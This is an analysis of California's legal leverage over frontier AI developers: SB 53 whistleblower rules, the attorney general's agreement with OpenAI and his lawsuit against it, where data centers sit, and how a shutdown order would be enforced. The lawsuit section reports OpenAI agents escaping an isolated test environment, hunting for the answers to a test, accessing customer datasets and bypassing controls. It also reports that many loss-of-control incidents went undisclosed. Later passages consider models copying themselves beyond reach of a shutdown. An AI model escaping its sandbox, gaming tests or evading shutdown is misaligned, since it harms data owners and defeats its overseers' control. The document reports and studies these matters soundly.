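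The law protects reports made "before or after" harm, as its author, Senator Scott Wiener, told the Public Press. The newspaper found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads already protect people who report hazards, whether or not the hazard is illegal, although Wiener said he knew of no earlier law protecting reports of safety practices that broke no law. The federal laws also cover contractors.

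An early version of the bill protected employees generally when they reported a "critical risk", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Shortly before the final vote, between September 2 and September 5, 2025, legislators limited the new protection to employees with safety roles and reduced what they could report, according to the Public Press. Wiener said soon afterward that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people and organizations involved.

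Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that sponsored the bill, defended the compromise by arguing that broader protections might lead more people to use them unfairly against the companies, and that developers had legitimate concerns about trade secrets. The argument has some force for public disclosures but is weaker for confidential reports to the attorney general, which California has exempted from its public records law. The law also requires reasonable cause, so an employee gains little from a frivolous report. A better defense of the narrow definition is that safety staff are best able to judge a catastrophic risk, but this does not justify excluding contractors who do the same work.

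Under section 1102.5, an employer that retaliates can be fined up to $10,000 per violation, which goes to the employee. SB 53 does not list retaliation among the violations subject to its $1 million penalty. It is unclear whether the $10,000 penalty applies when an employee reports only a danger that breaks no law, because the penalty is written for violations of section 1102.5. A fine of this size will not deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit might, because a senior researcher's lost salary and stock could be worth millions of dollars and the company may have to pay both sides' lawyers.

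Employees may also doubt that officials would understand a technical warning. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. Every respondent from a frontier laboratory had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Respondents may be more worried than their colleagues, but the problem is real, because a report about a model's behavior is useful only if someone in the attorney general's office can judge it. Ganz and Koch note that the office has announced plans to hire an AI expert.

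### What employees have done so far

OpenAI's former exit agreements show the kind of pressure these laws are meant to reduce. William Saunders, a safety researcher who resigned in February 2024, told a US Senate hearing in September 2024 that departing employees would lose all their equity unless they signed. The agreement barred them from criticizing OpenAI or telling anyone they had signed it. OpenAI abandoned the practice in May 2024 after press reports about it. The following month, Saunders and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns more freely.

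SB 53 would now forbid an agreement that stopped a covered employee from going to the attorney general, but not necessarily one that only banned public criticism. The Public Press points out that the law does not specifically address taking back equity. However, taking back a covered employee's equity because they had made a protected report would be hard to describe as anything except retaliation.

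Some employees have chosen to resign and speak publicly. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. SB 53 does not specifically protect public warnings like these. They can draw far more attention than a confidential report, but they are less useful to officials unless the speaker also provides evidence. Someone who wrote a company's safety reports would be an obvious person for investigators to ask about their accuracy.

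What employees know could decide the attorney general's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. To prove what the company knew, the state will need internal messages and testimony from people who worked there.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often employees have used SB 53. Their reports are exempt from the public records law, and arbitration can hide disputes over retaliation. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual anonymized summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. A low number of reports could mean that the companies are behaving well or that their staff are afraid to report. The summary would be more informative if it also included how many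 reports led to investigations.

### Federal whistleblower law

Federal law protects some AI employees wherever they work in the United States. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the Securities and Exchange Commission pay people whose information leads to successful enforcement 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, while California's SB 53 offers no reward. A researcher in Texas who knew that a publicly traded developer had lied to investors about its safety tests might therefore do better under federal law than under California's.

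These laws protect investors, so they do not help someone who reports a dangerous model if the company has told investors the truth about it. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill that gap. Luskin wrote that October that the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations in good faith, with no minimum level of harm, and would void agreements that force them into arbitration. Congress had not enacted it by then. If Congress enacted it in that form, a safety researcher would no longer need to work in California to have strong protection.

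## The attorney general's agreement with OpenAI and lawsuit against it

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has used the state's powers most visibly against OpenAI. In 2025 he relied on charity law to negotiate over the company's plan to restructure, and he obtained a promise that its headquarters would stay in California. OpenAI also had leverage in those negotiations, because the state stood to lose jobs and tax revenue if the company left. In 2026 Bonta sued the company over how it tests its models.

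### Charity law and the restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. It later added a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' earnings, and The Markup (2025) describes that cap as a barrier to raising money. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning that arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Meta, a competitor, had written to Bonta earlier that month urging him to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company.

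Bonta had a say in the plan because OpenAI was a charity active in California. In a court filing against Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) describes the nonprofit as a Delaware corporation registered in California as an out-of-state nonprofit, with its principal place of business there. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could review the plan because the nonprofit was incorporated in her state. The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI bases California's authority on the state's charity supervision law, which covers "foreign" nonprofits (those formed outside California) that do business or hold assets in the state. A charity managed from Seattle with a laboratory in San Francisco would also meet that test. OpenAI's headquarters strengthened Bonta's position because it put much of the charity's work and property in California, but the law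 did not require a charity to be headquartered there.

The extent of this authority was open to dispute. In a footnote to a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) mentioned arguments about the scope of his office's powers and whether California or Delaware law applied. One was based on the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state of incorporation usually governs relations among a corporation's directors, officers and owners. The two sides settled before any court had to decide.

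In the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, members of a coalition of California nonprofits argued that Bonta could go much further and require OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets, which they valued at more than $300 billion, to other nonprofits. He would probably have had to win a lawsuit to do that. But he could pressure OpenAI without winning one, because about $19 billion of investment was tied to the restructuring, according to Outlook Business. A long court case could have cost the company that money even if it won, so a promise not to object was the most valuable thing Bonta could offer.

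In May 2025, months before it signed any agreement, OpenAI changed its plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It said it had decided this after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. This was probably OpenAI's largest concession, but California can't take sole credit because Delaware was reviewing the same plan.

### The reported talks about leaving California

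In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed moving the company out of California if the state blocked the restructuring. According to SFist (2025), the newspaper cited unnamed people close to the company and described the move as a "last-ditch" option. OpenAI told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that it had "no plans to leave". Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025) calls this reply swift and unambiguous, but the report and the reply could both be true, because executives can discuss a last resort without planning to use it.

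On October 28, 2025, after the deal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that he had told Bonta two weeks earlier that, unlike other companies, OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. That conversation would have taken place around October 10 and 13, when OpenAI formally notified the attorney general of the transaction. If Altman's account is right, the company gave up the threat before the parties agreed on the final terms. But Bonta had already read in the press that executives were considering a move, and he could take that into account without OpenAI repeating the warning.

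Moving would have been a poor way for OpenAI to escape charity law. The nonprofit had worked and held assets in California for almost ten years, and Bonta could have sued before it left. Taking the assets to another state might also have given him grounds to object. Jennings would have kept her authority wherever the company went, because it came from OpenAI's incorporation in Delaware. In the earlier cost model, a company pays to move so that it can escape a rule, but OpenAI would probably still have faced both attorneys general after paying.

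A departure would still have hurt California. The memorandum credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars of positive economic impact in the state every year. It also refers to further hiring, more office space and "material local and state tax revenue". These benefits have little to do with whether a charity is using its assets properly, so their inclusion suggests that keeping OpenAI in California was one of the things Bonta was bargaining for, and that the company could offer to stay as one concession in return for his approval.

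### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI and the attorney general's office signed the memorandum on October 27, 2025. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, provided that the information OpenAI had given him was accurate and complete. The table lists the terms that matter most for the state's leverage.

| Paragraph | Term | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The nonprofit and the new company have their headquarters in California | Subject to the mission and to directors' duties under Delaware law |
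| 11 | A safety committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release | The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and the state cannot order a halt |
| 18 | Senior company staff are available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and a committee of the nonprofit's board twice a year | No right to inspect laboratories or demand particular documents |
| 19(d) | The nonprofit gives 21 days' written notice before consenting to move either headquarters out of California | No stated power to refuse |
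| 24 | San Francisco's state court resolves disputes about the memorandum | Does not cover other disputes |

The safety committee is the term of the agreement that affects AI models most directly. It can stop a release even when the model is within the risk limits OpenAI set for itself. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* that the terms envision a "pretty active role" for the committee, but that its value would depend on who served on it and how closely they were tied to the company.

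SB 53, which had become law only four weeks before the memorandum, lets each large developer choose its own safety standards. The memorandum goes further on governance by specifying who inside OpenAI can overrule a decision to release a model, but it adds no outside test of whether the committee makes good decisions.

The meetings give the attorney general's office a regular source of information that it lacks for other developers. OpenAI has to help set the agenda and provide "timely information about its operations". But Bonta needed a subpoena to investigate the company in 2026, and he says its response contained little of substance. A duty to attend meetings seems of limited use once the company thinks the attorney general may sue.

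### How firmly the promise to stay binds OpenAI

Bonta describes the promise in stronger terms than the memorandum does. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), he said he had secured "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California". Under paragraph 1 of the memorandum, both headquarters will be in the state, but this is "subject to the NFP Board's ability to advance the mission" (the NFP is the nonprofit) and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. The paragraph appears to allow a move if directors conclude in good faith that the mission requires one.

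If California limited the use of AI models in designing their successors in 2028, and OpenAI's directors then decided to move the headquarters to Texas, the nonprofit would have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice. Under paragraph 20, the notice must include all material facts and does not count as filed if it is incomplete, so officials could delay the start of the 21 days by showing that a material fact was missing. They could also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. When the period ended, they could sue in San Francisco, but they would have no explicit right to forbid the move.

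In court, the state's best argument might come from the rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety questions. If OpenAI was moving to escape a safety law, the attorney general could argue that the move was a safety decision, which lower costs or faster growth could not justify. OpenAI would answer that choosing a headquarters is an ordinary business matter, and that falling behind competitors would itself harm the mission. OpenAI would have a good chance of winning, because the judge would apply Delaware law, which generally gives directors wide discretion when they act in good faith and without a conflict of interest.

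The notice clause may also have a gap. It requires notice before the nonprofit consents to a relocation, but the memorandum's separate list of company decisions that need the nonprofit's approval does not include relocation. OpenAI might argue that the company could move without the nonprofit's consent, and so without giving notice. The argument is not very attractive, because the nonprofit appoints the company's directors and paragraph 1 would still apply, but clearer drafting would have ruled it out.

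The memorandum also does not define a headquarters or require OpenAI to keep any number of researchers in California. It mentions hiring only in the introductory recitals, before the terms the parties agreed to. OpenAI could keep its executives in San Francisco and do more and more of its research in Dublin or Texas without breaking paragraph 1. The state would keep general jurisdiction over the company, but it would lose easy access to many of the witnesses and records that make a local headquarters useful.

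The agreement sets no fixed penalty if OpenAI leaves California. The attorney general could argue that he agreed not to object to the restructuring partly because OpenAI promised to stay, and ask a court to enforce that promise or award another remedy. Asking a judge to undo the whole restructuring would be much less realistic once OpenAI had sold shares to the public. But the agreement has no end date and neither side can cancel it alone, so it should outlast Bonta's time in office. OpenAI has also accepted the authority of San Francisco's court even if it later moves.

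The promise therefore makes a move slower and more public, and it gives the state an opportunity to sue. Three weeks' warning is useful because it lets an attorney general seek a court order before staff and records leave. But the promise falls far short of a ban, and OpenAI gave up very little by making it if the company was telling the truth when it said it had no plans to leave.

### Critics of the agreement

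Most critics of the deal cared more about who would benefit from OpenAI's charitable assets than about where the company was based. Under the restructuring, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent charity. CalMatters reports that the coalition had a precedent in Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that began as a nonprofit, moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s, and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

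The coalition also objected that the same people could sit on both boards. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, said the safety committee needed more independence to work well. The memorandum required the nonprofit to have, within a year, a director other than Kolter who did not also serve on the company's board. OpenAI met this requirement on September 9, 2026, by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard on the agreement's first year, points out that the appointment came about six weeks before the deadline and that, even afterward, only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors were not also on the company's board.

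Critics have kept asking Bonta to use his powers. In a letter described by the Economic Security Project, a coalition asked him to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI goes public, and to check whether the company is keeping its commitments. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reports that in May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI asked him to investigate a contract with the chip company Cerebras Systems. EyesOnOpenAI saw the contract as further evidence that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission.

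In Bonta's view, his office's year-and-a-half investigation had won concessions that would keep charitable assets for their intended purpose and make safety a priority. He also promised to keep "a close eye" on the company. The review clearly had an effect, since the nonprofit kept the control it would have lost under the original plan. The critics have a stronger case on independence. The nonprofit shares nine of its 11 directors with the company it supervises, so it is not well placed to stop that company. The attorney general accepted this arrangement even though investors' money gave him unusual bargaining power. He might have obtained more if he had been willing to risk a lawsuit, the loss of the investment and perhaps OpenAI's departure.

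The safety committee had authority over both the development and release of OpenAI's models, but this did not prevent the testing failure that led Bonta to sue the following year.

### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began when OpenAI's agents got out of a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated, and it lasted about two and a half days. Xinhua reports that Hugging Face concluded the agents had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI acknowledged in an August report that its models had bypassed its controls and also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure.

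Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. He sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. The 2025 memorandum did not prevent the suit because its terms do not determine either side's rights in other litigation.

The unfair competition claim is mainly about OpenAI's public statements. According to the California Attorney General, the company assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, the company told his office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.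 The gap may help the state show that the public had a misleading picture, although failing to publish every incident is not automatically deceptive.

The public nuisance claim is about the testing itself. Bonta argues that OpenAI endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer by removing safeguards from powerful models during experiments. He cites later discoveries of similar attacks, including on foreign government databases that held health information. This claim is more ambitious, because much of the harm it describes has not yet happened. It would also affect OpenAI's research the most, because OpenAI would have to change its experiments to remove a nuisance, whereas it could settle a complaint about misleading statements by correcting them.

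Bonta is seeking court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits and the usual penalty of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court found 100,000 misleading communications and held both defendants responsible for each one, the penalties would total $500 million, far more than SB 53 allows for a single violation. Tracing profits could be harder, since nobody was paying to use the experimental models. The state would probably have to argue that OpenAI's safety claims helped it sell other products.

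OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. His point about other laboratories may help OpenAI argue that its testing was no worse than normal industry practice. It is a weaker answer to the unfair competition claim, because OpenAI's description of its own supervision could be inaccurate even if every developer shares the problem.

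Bonta repeated the accusations in his weekly newsletter on November 22, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). As of early December, no ruling or formal answer from OpenAI appeared to be public, so the allegations about what the company knew remain unproven.

### The lawsuit by Public Citizen and other nonprofits

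Four days before Bonta sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed their unfair competition suit against OpenAI and four other developers in the same court. Their complaint asks for much more than his. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for them.

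The nonprofits argue that much of the work of developing frontier AI is an unlawful business practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they list five such practices, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. They support the claim with company executives' warnings that the technology could cause catastrophic harm.

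Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property, and they cannot collect civil penalties. A judge may also hesitate to halt a whole field of research under a general business statute when the Legislature has passed a law, SB 53, that regulates the same companies and lets them continue that research. Bonta's request for safer testing at one company after a specific incident is much easier for a court to grant.

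### Which steps needed OpenAI to be based in California

At least eight states where OpenAI is not headquartered had sued the company before Bonta filed his case, over harm that they say ChatGPT caused to children and other users. Florida sued on June 1, 2026, and its claims included unfair trade practices and public nuisance, the same two theories that California later used. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land, four times California's figure. But Florida's case concerns a product that people in Florida use, while California's concerns experiments on models that no customer could buy, designed and supervised by people who work mostly in San Francisco.

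The table gives a judgment about each step if OpenAI had been based in another state but still had customers in California.

| Step | Could California have taken it? |
| --- | --- |
| Review the restructuring | Yes, if the nonprofit did business or held assets in California |
| Obtain a promise to keep the headquarters in the state | No, because there would have been no headquarters to keep |
| Obtain the safety committee terms and regular meetings | Probably, as conditions for not objecting |
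| Subpoena the company | Yes, but the company would have had more grounds to resist and its staff would have been harder to question |
| Seek penalties for misleading Californians | Yes |
| Seek an order changing how the company tests unreleased models | Perhaps, if the tests endangered Californians, but the company could have contested the state's authority over its laboratory |

The nonprofits' case depends more on where the defendants are based. They are asking a California court to stop research as well as sales, and four of their five targets belong to companies with headquarters in the state. Those companies are subject to general jurisdiction there and usually can't use the plaintiffs' location to move the case to federal court. A Texas company with a Palo Alto laboratory, such as SpaceX, can more easily contest both points.

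Bonta got his best results in 2025 by using charity law, but he can't use it in the same way against the other developers in the Bay Area. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, not a charity, and Meta and Alphabet are ordinary companies. If Anthropic wanted to change its structure or move to Texas, it would not need comparable approval from the attorney general.

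## Data centers, subsidiaries and incorporation outside California

A frontier developer needs little in California except its people. The largest data centers it uses are in other states, and another company often owns them. The developer is usually incorporated in Delaware and has subsidiaries abroad. California can give orders to the people who run these operations, but its officials cannot enter a data center in Indiana and shut it down.

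### Where the computers are

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company documents. The table lists the largest site that Epoch AI links to each of the five developers with major research staff in the Bay Area, as of late November 2026. Capacity means power for the computing hardware alone, without cooling.

| Developer | Largest known site | Owner of the chips | Capacity | Largest planned capacity at one site |
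| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX's AI division | Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceX's AI division | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW at the same site, 2027 |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW at the same site, 2028 |
| OpenAI | Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,750 MW in New Mexico, 2028 |
| Meta | Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 1,632 MW at Hyperion, Louisiana, 2028 |
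| Google | Pryor (North), Oklahoma | Google | Under 473 MW | Outside the five largest |

The planned figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). About one in five of its power estimates is off by a factor of more than 1.4, according to Epoch AI. Google's figure is inferred from an earlier version of the ranking, which put Pryor fifth in the world by computing capacity but outside the top five by power, where the fifth-place site had 473 MW.

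A large data center is not necessarily used to train models. The evidence of training is strongest for Colossus 2. SpaceX told investors in May 2026 that it was training Grok 5 there (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's other Memphis site, Colossus 1, has more than 300 MW, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). But The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic will mainly use the capacity it rents from SpaceX to answer subscribers' requests (inference). Anthropic may also use a 284 MW Amazon site in Canton, Mississippi, though Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* (2026) labels that link speculative.

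None of these sites is in California. Texas has 15 of the 99 data centers that Epoch AI covers, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. California is not among the top five states, so it can have four at most. The list somewhat understates California's position because Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that will stay below about 100 MW. Epoch AI warns that its coverage of larger sites is also incomplete.

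California has a few hundred smaller data centers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Centers in California* (2026) found that every existing one uses less than 100 MW. The 19 largest, some of which are only planned, have an average peak demand of 92 MW. Together they would draw about 1,750 MW at peak, less than Amazon's New Carlisle site is due to reach in 2028. All but two are in the Bay Area, and 12 are in a four-square-mile area of San Jose and Santa Clara.

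California accounts for about 5 percent of national data center power demand, and its share would fall to 1 percent if companies build what they now plan, according to a *San Francisco Chronicle* analysis cited in Begert's *The other anti-data center movement*. These figures cover all data centers, including those that store bank records or stream films. California probably has an even smaller share of the machines that train frontier models.

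### Why developers build elsewhere

Electricity is the main reason AI developers build data centers outside California. Begert reports that industrial customers in the state pay more than double the national average for power and may wait years for a connection. GovTech's *Silicon Valley's AI Boom Hits a Wall* describes a finished four-story data center in Santa Clara that stands empty because the city's utility will not complete a $450 million upgrade until 2028. Silicon Valley added 25 MW of data center capacity in the year to June 2025, compared with 969 MW in Atlanta.

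State permitting also keeps buildings small. A data center needs backup generators, and the California Energy Commission licenses generating plants above 50 MW but can exempt those below 100 MW, so developers have a good reason to stay under 100 MW. Land near San Jose is expensive, and California offers data centers no tax breaks, whereas Virginia exempts major ones from sales tax on equipment. Local opposition is strong, as it is in Virginia, Texas and Ohio. A few developers have proposed larger sites in California anyway, including one of 417 MW in Santa Clara.

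Training can also be done far from the engineers. A run that lasts months is no worse for being 2,000 miles away, whereas a person waiting for an answer may notice a delay. For this reason, the California State Assembly's *AI's Energy Impacts* (2026), a briefing for legislators, predicts that training will go where power is cheap and inference will stay closer to users. The prediction about inference looks doubtful for chatbots, since Anthropic is using Memphis to serve subscribers everywhere.

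Frontier AI data centers now need so much power that California could hardly supply it. StorageReview lists Anthropic agreements for up to 5 gigawatts with Amazon and another 5 with Google and the chip company Broadcom. Together they equal about a fifth of the highest demand ever recorded on California's grid.

California therefore lacks a kind of leverage that Tennessee, Indiana and Texas have. Officials in those states can refuse a building permit, delay a grid connection or inspect a site. California's recent legislation on data centers mostly concerns who pays for their electricity. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes two bills that the Legislature passed on August 31, 2026, which require special rates for large data centers. SB 53 provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but only if the Legislature funds it, and owning it would not give the state control over other clusters.

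But data centers employ few people. Ted Egan, San Francisco's chief economist, has given this as a reason to doubt that they bring much economic benefit, according to a *San Francisco Chronicle* article that GovTech republished. The small staff also matters for enforcement. A technician in Indiana can say whether the chips were running, but the people who know what the model did, and what managers knew about it, are mostly in San Francisco.

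### Landlords, subsidiaries and Delaware

Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle and Oracle owns those at Abilene, so Anthropic and OpenAI are tenants with long commitments at their largest sites. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time, as *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn 2026) points out.

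SpaceX, a competitor based in Texas, owns the machines and has leverage over Anthropic that no California official has. Either side can end the Memphis agreements on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could take away a large part of the capacity Anthropic uses to serve customers.

The customer in those agreements is Anthropic PBC, the main company. That makes the chain of responsibility fairly clear, because the company that directs the research also rents the computers. A developer could instead sign leases through a separate subsidiary, as many large companies do to limit liability or to borrow against particular assets.

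Subsidiaries are already normal for sales abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Irish companies to contract with customers in much of Europe, which gives those customers a local company to sue and European regulators one to supervise. This has little effect on California's power over research, because the staff who decide what the next model will be still work for the American company.

Research offices abroad matter more. Google DeepMind's London researchers work for a British subsidiary of Alphabet, and OpenAI and Anthropic also have research staff in London. California can order a parent company to instruct its subsidiary, but it has much less direct power over the subsidiary's staff. This is a small loss if the London office only contributes to a model directed from San Francisco, but if the office starts training its own models, the most important witnesses and decisions could be in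 another country.

Incorporation is the weakest practical tie between a company and a state. A company can be a Delaware corporation with nothing in the state except a registered agent, who accepts its legal papers. Delaware law still determines who controls the company and what its directors owe its stockholders. According to Mowshowitz, a special class of stock will let Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely, and with the employees' support they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to oversee the company. The founders exercise those rights from San Francisco, though Delaware courts would hear a dispute over them.

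A section of California's Corporations Code applies some of the state's corporate rules, such as those on electing directors, to out-of-state corporations that do most of their business in California and have mostly Californian stockholders. The section exempts companies listed on the main stock exchanges, and Delaware's Supreme Court refused in 2005 to let it displace Delaware law. Neither state's corporate law governs how developers test their models.

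### Which company is the "developer"?

SB 53 imposes its duties on frontier developers, and a corporate group may contain several companies that could qualify. The act defines an affiliate as a person that controls another, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it, but uses the term only in the revenue test. A subsidiary with no income can therefore become a large frontier developer because of its group's revenue, but the parent does not become one merely because it owns the subsidiary.

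This rule prevents the simplest form of avoidance, in which a rich company puts its research into a shell company with no revenue, but it leaves at least four questions open.

The definition covers a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. For a Google model, that could mean the company in Mountain View that approved and paid for the work, the British company whose researchers designed the model, or both. The definition does not limit a model to one developer, so a court could hold both companies responsible. A cloud company that only rents out machines is probably not a developer, because its customer initiates the training.

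SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue but does not expressly combine their computing. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and a sister company refines it with another 0.2 × 10^26. The finished model passes the act's threshold of 10^26 operations, because later refinement is added to the original run, but neither company used that much computing. The attorney general would argue that the full total counts toward whoever refines the model. That is the better reading, given the instruction to construe the act liberally, but the text could be clearer.

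A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a new model available to a third party. Suppose a Nevada subsidiary trains a model and gives it to a California affiliate, which sells access. If the affiliate counts as a third party, the subsidiary must publish a report when it hands over the model. If not, the subsidiary could argue that it never deployed the model, and the affiliate could argue that it never trained one. A judge would probably reject these arguments as an evasion, perhaps by treating the affiliate as the developer's agent.

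The new whistleblower section forbids retaliation by a frontier developer. If a separate service company employs the safety researchers, that company could argue that the ban does not apply to it. California's older whistleblower law would still protect the researchers when they report a violation.

These gaps have mattered little so far because the act requires documents that large developers had mostly published already. They would matter much more if lawmakers used the same definition for independent testing or shutdown orders. The withdrawn "AI Worker Protection" measure handled affiliates better because it took their combined operations into account.

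### One training run from approval to storage

This example follows a training run at a developer organized like Anthropic, with headquarters in San Francisco and Amazon's machines in Indiana. The corporate facts are real, while the operational steps are typical of the industry, and developers do not publish them in full.

Executives in San Francisco approve the training run and decide how much computing power to use, which safety tests the model must pass and whether to accept the risks. If the run is expensive enough, the board also votes on it, and Delaware law defines the directors' duties.

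Researchers and engineers, most of them in San Francisco, write the training code and choose the data. The code may be stored on a cloud server in Oregon or Virginia, but the server's location hardly affects who controls the code, because the company decides who may change it.

The main company rents the computers from Amazon, which supplies power, cooling and working chips but doesn't choose what the model learns. An engineer with the right credentials starts the training job from a laptop in San Francisco, and software in Indiana divides the work among hundreds of thousands of chips.

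The model's weights first exist in Indiana. The system saves copies, called checkpoints, at intervals so that a hardware failure does not destroy months of work. To serve customers, the developer later sends the finished weights to other data centers, possibly in several states and countries. No complete copy has to enter California. SB 53 can still cover the risks of storing the model elsewhere, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's storage without specifying a location.

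The engineer on duty can stop the run by canceling the job, an executive can order it canceled, and a security team can withdraw the credentials it needs. Amazon can also cut off the machines, and so can the electric utility, though less neatly. Of these, only Amazon and the utility can act without the developer's consent.

### A shutdown order along the same chain

Suppose the Legislature has adopted the shutdown power the administration recommended, and the state orders this developer to stop a dangerous model. The table shows how that order would pass along the chain.

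| Who could act | Usual location | What California can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executives | San Francisco | Order them to act, and ask a court to punish refusal |
| Engineers with access to the job | San Francisco, with some abroad | Bind those in California directly and the rest through the company |
| Amazon, as owner of the machines | Seattle and Indiana | Ask for help, or try to bring Amazon under the order |
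| Electric utility and police | Indiana | Ask Indiana officials |
| Other cloud companies that sell the model | Several states and countries | Make the developer tell them to stop |
| Outsiders who hold a copy | Possibly unknown | Very little |

If the executives obey, the distance to Indiana doesn't matter. They tell the engineers to cancel the job, withdraw the model's access to other systems and stop answering customers' requests. This could take minutes and wouldn't require Indiana's permission.

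However, the recommended power is meant for a company that refuses to contain a dangerous system. California would then have to go to court and rely on the threat of contempt. Most executives would probably comply before a judge jailed them, but even a fast court case takes hours or days, and the model would keep running in the meantime.

California would find it hard to bypass the developer. Its police have no authority in Indiana. An injunction against the developer also binds people who knowingly help it disobey, and state lawyers could argue that this includes Amazon once it has notice of the injunction. Amazon would answer that it is only performing an existing contract, in another state, for a customer the order already binds. Amazon's lawyers might still advise suspending the account, since cloud contracts commonly allow this when a customer creates a security risk.

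An Indiana court would not have to act on a California emergency order at once, because the constitutional duty to respect other states' judgments applies to final judgments and an emergency order is temporary. Even if the order were final, Indiana would use its own enforcement methods, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Baker v. General Motors* (1998). Indiana's officials might help if they thought the danger was real, but California could not make them.

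An order to a developer may also fail to stop copies of its models that others hold. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell other developers' models through their own cloud services, so the developer would have to tell each of them to stop and rely on its contracts if they refused. An order cannot recall weights that a company has let the public download, as Meta has done with several models, or a model that has copied itself to strangers' computers. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can leave the machines their developer assigned to them, though it did not involve a model copying itself in this way.

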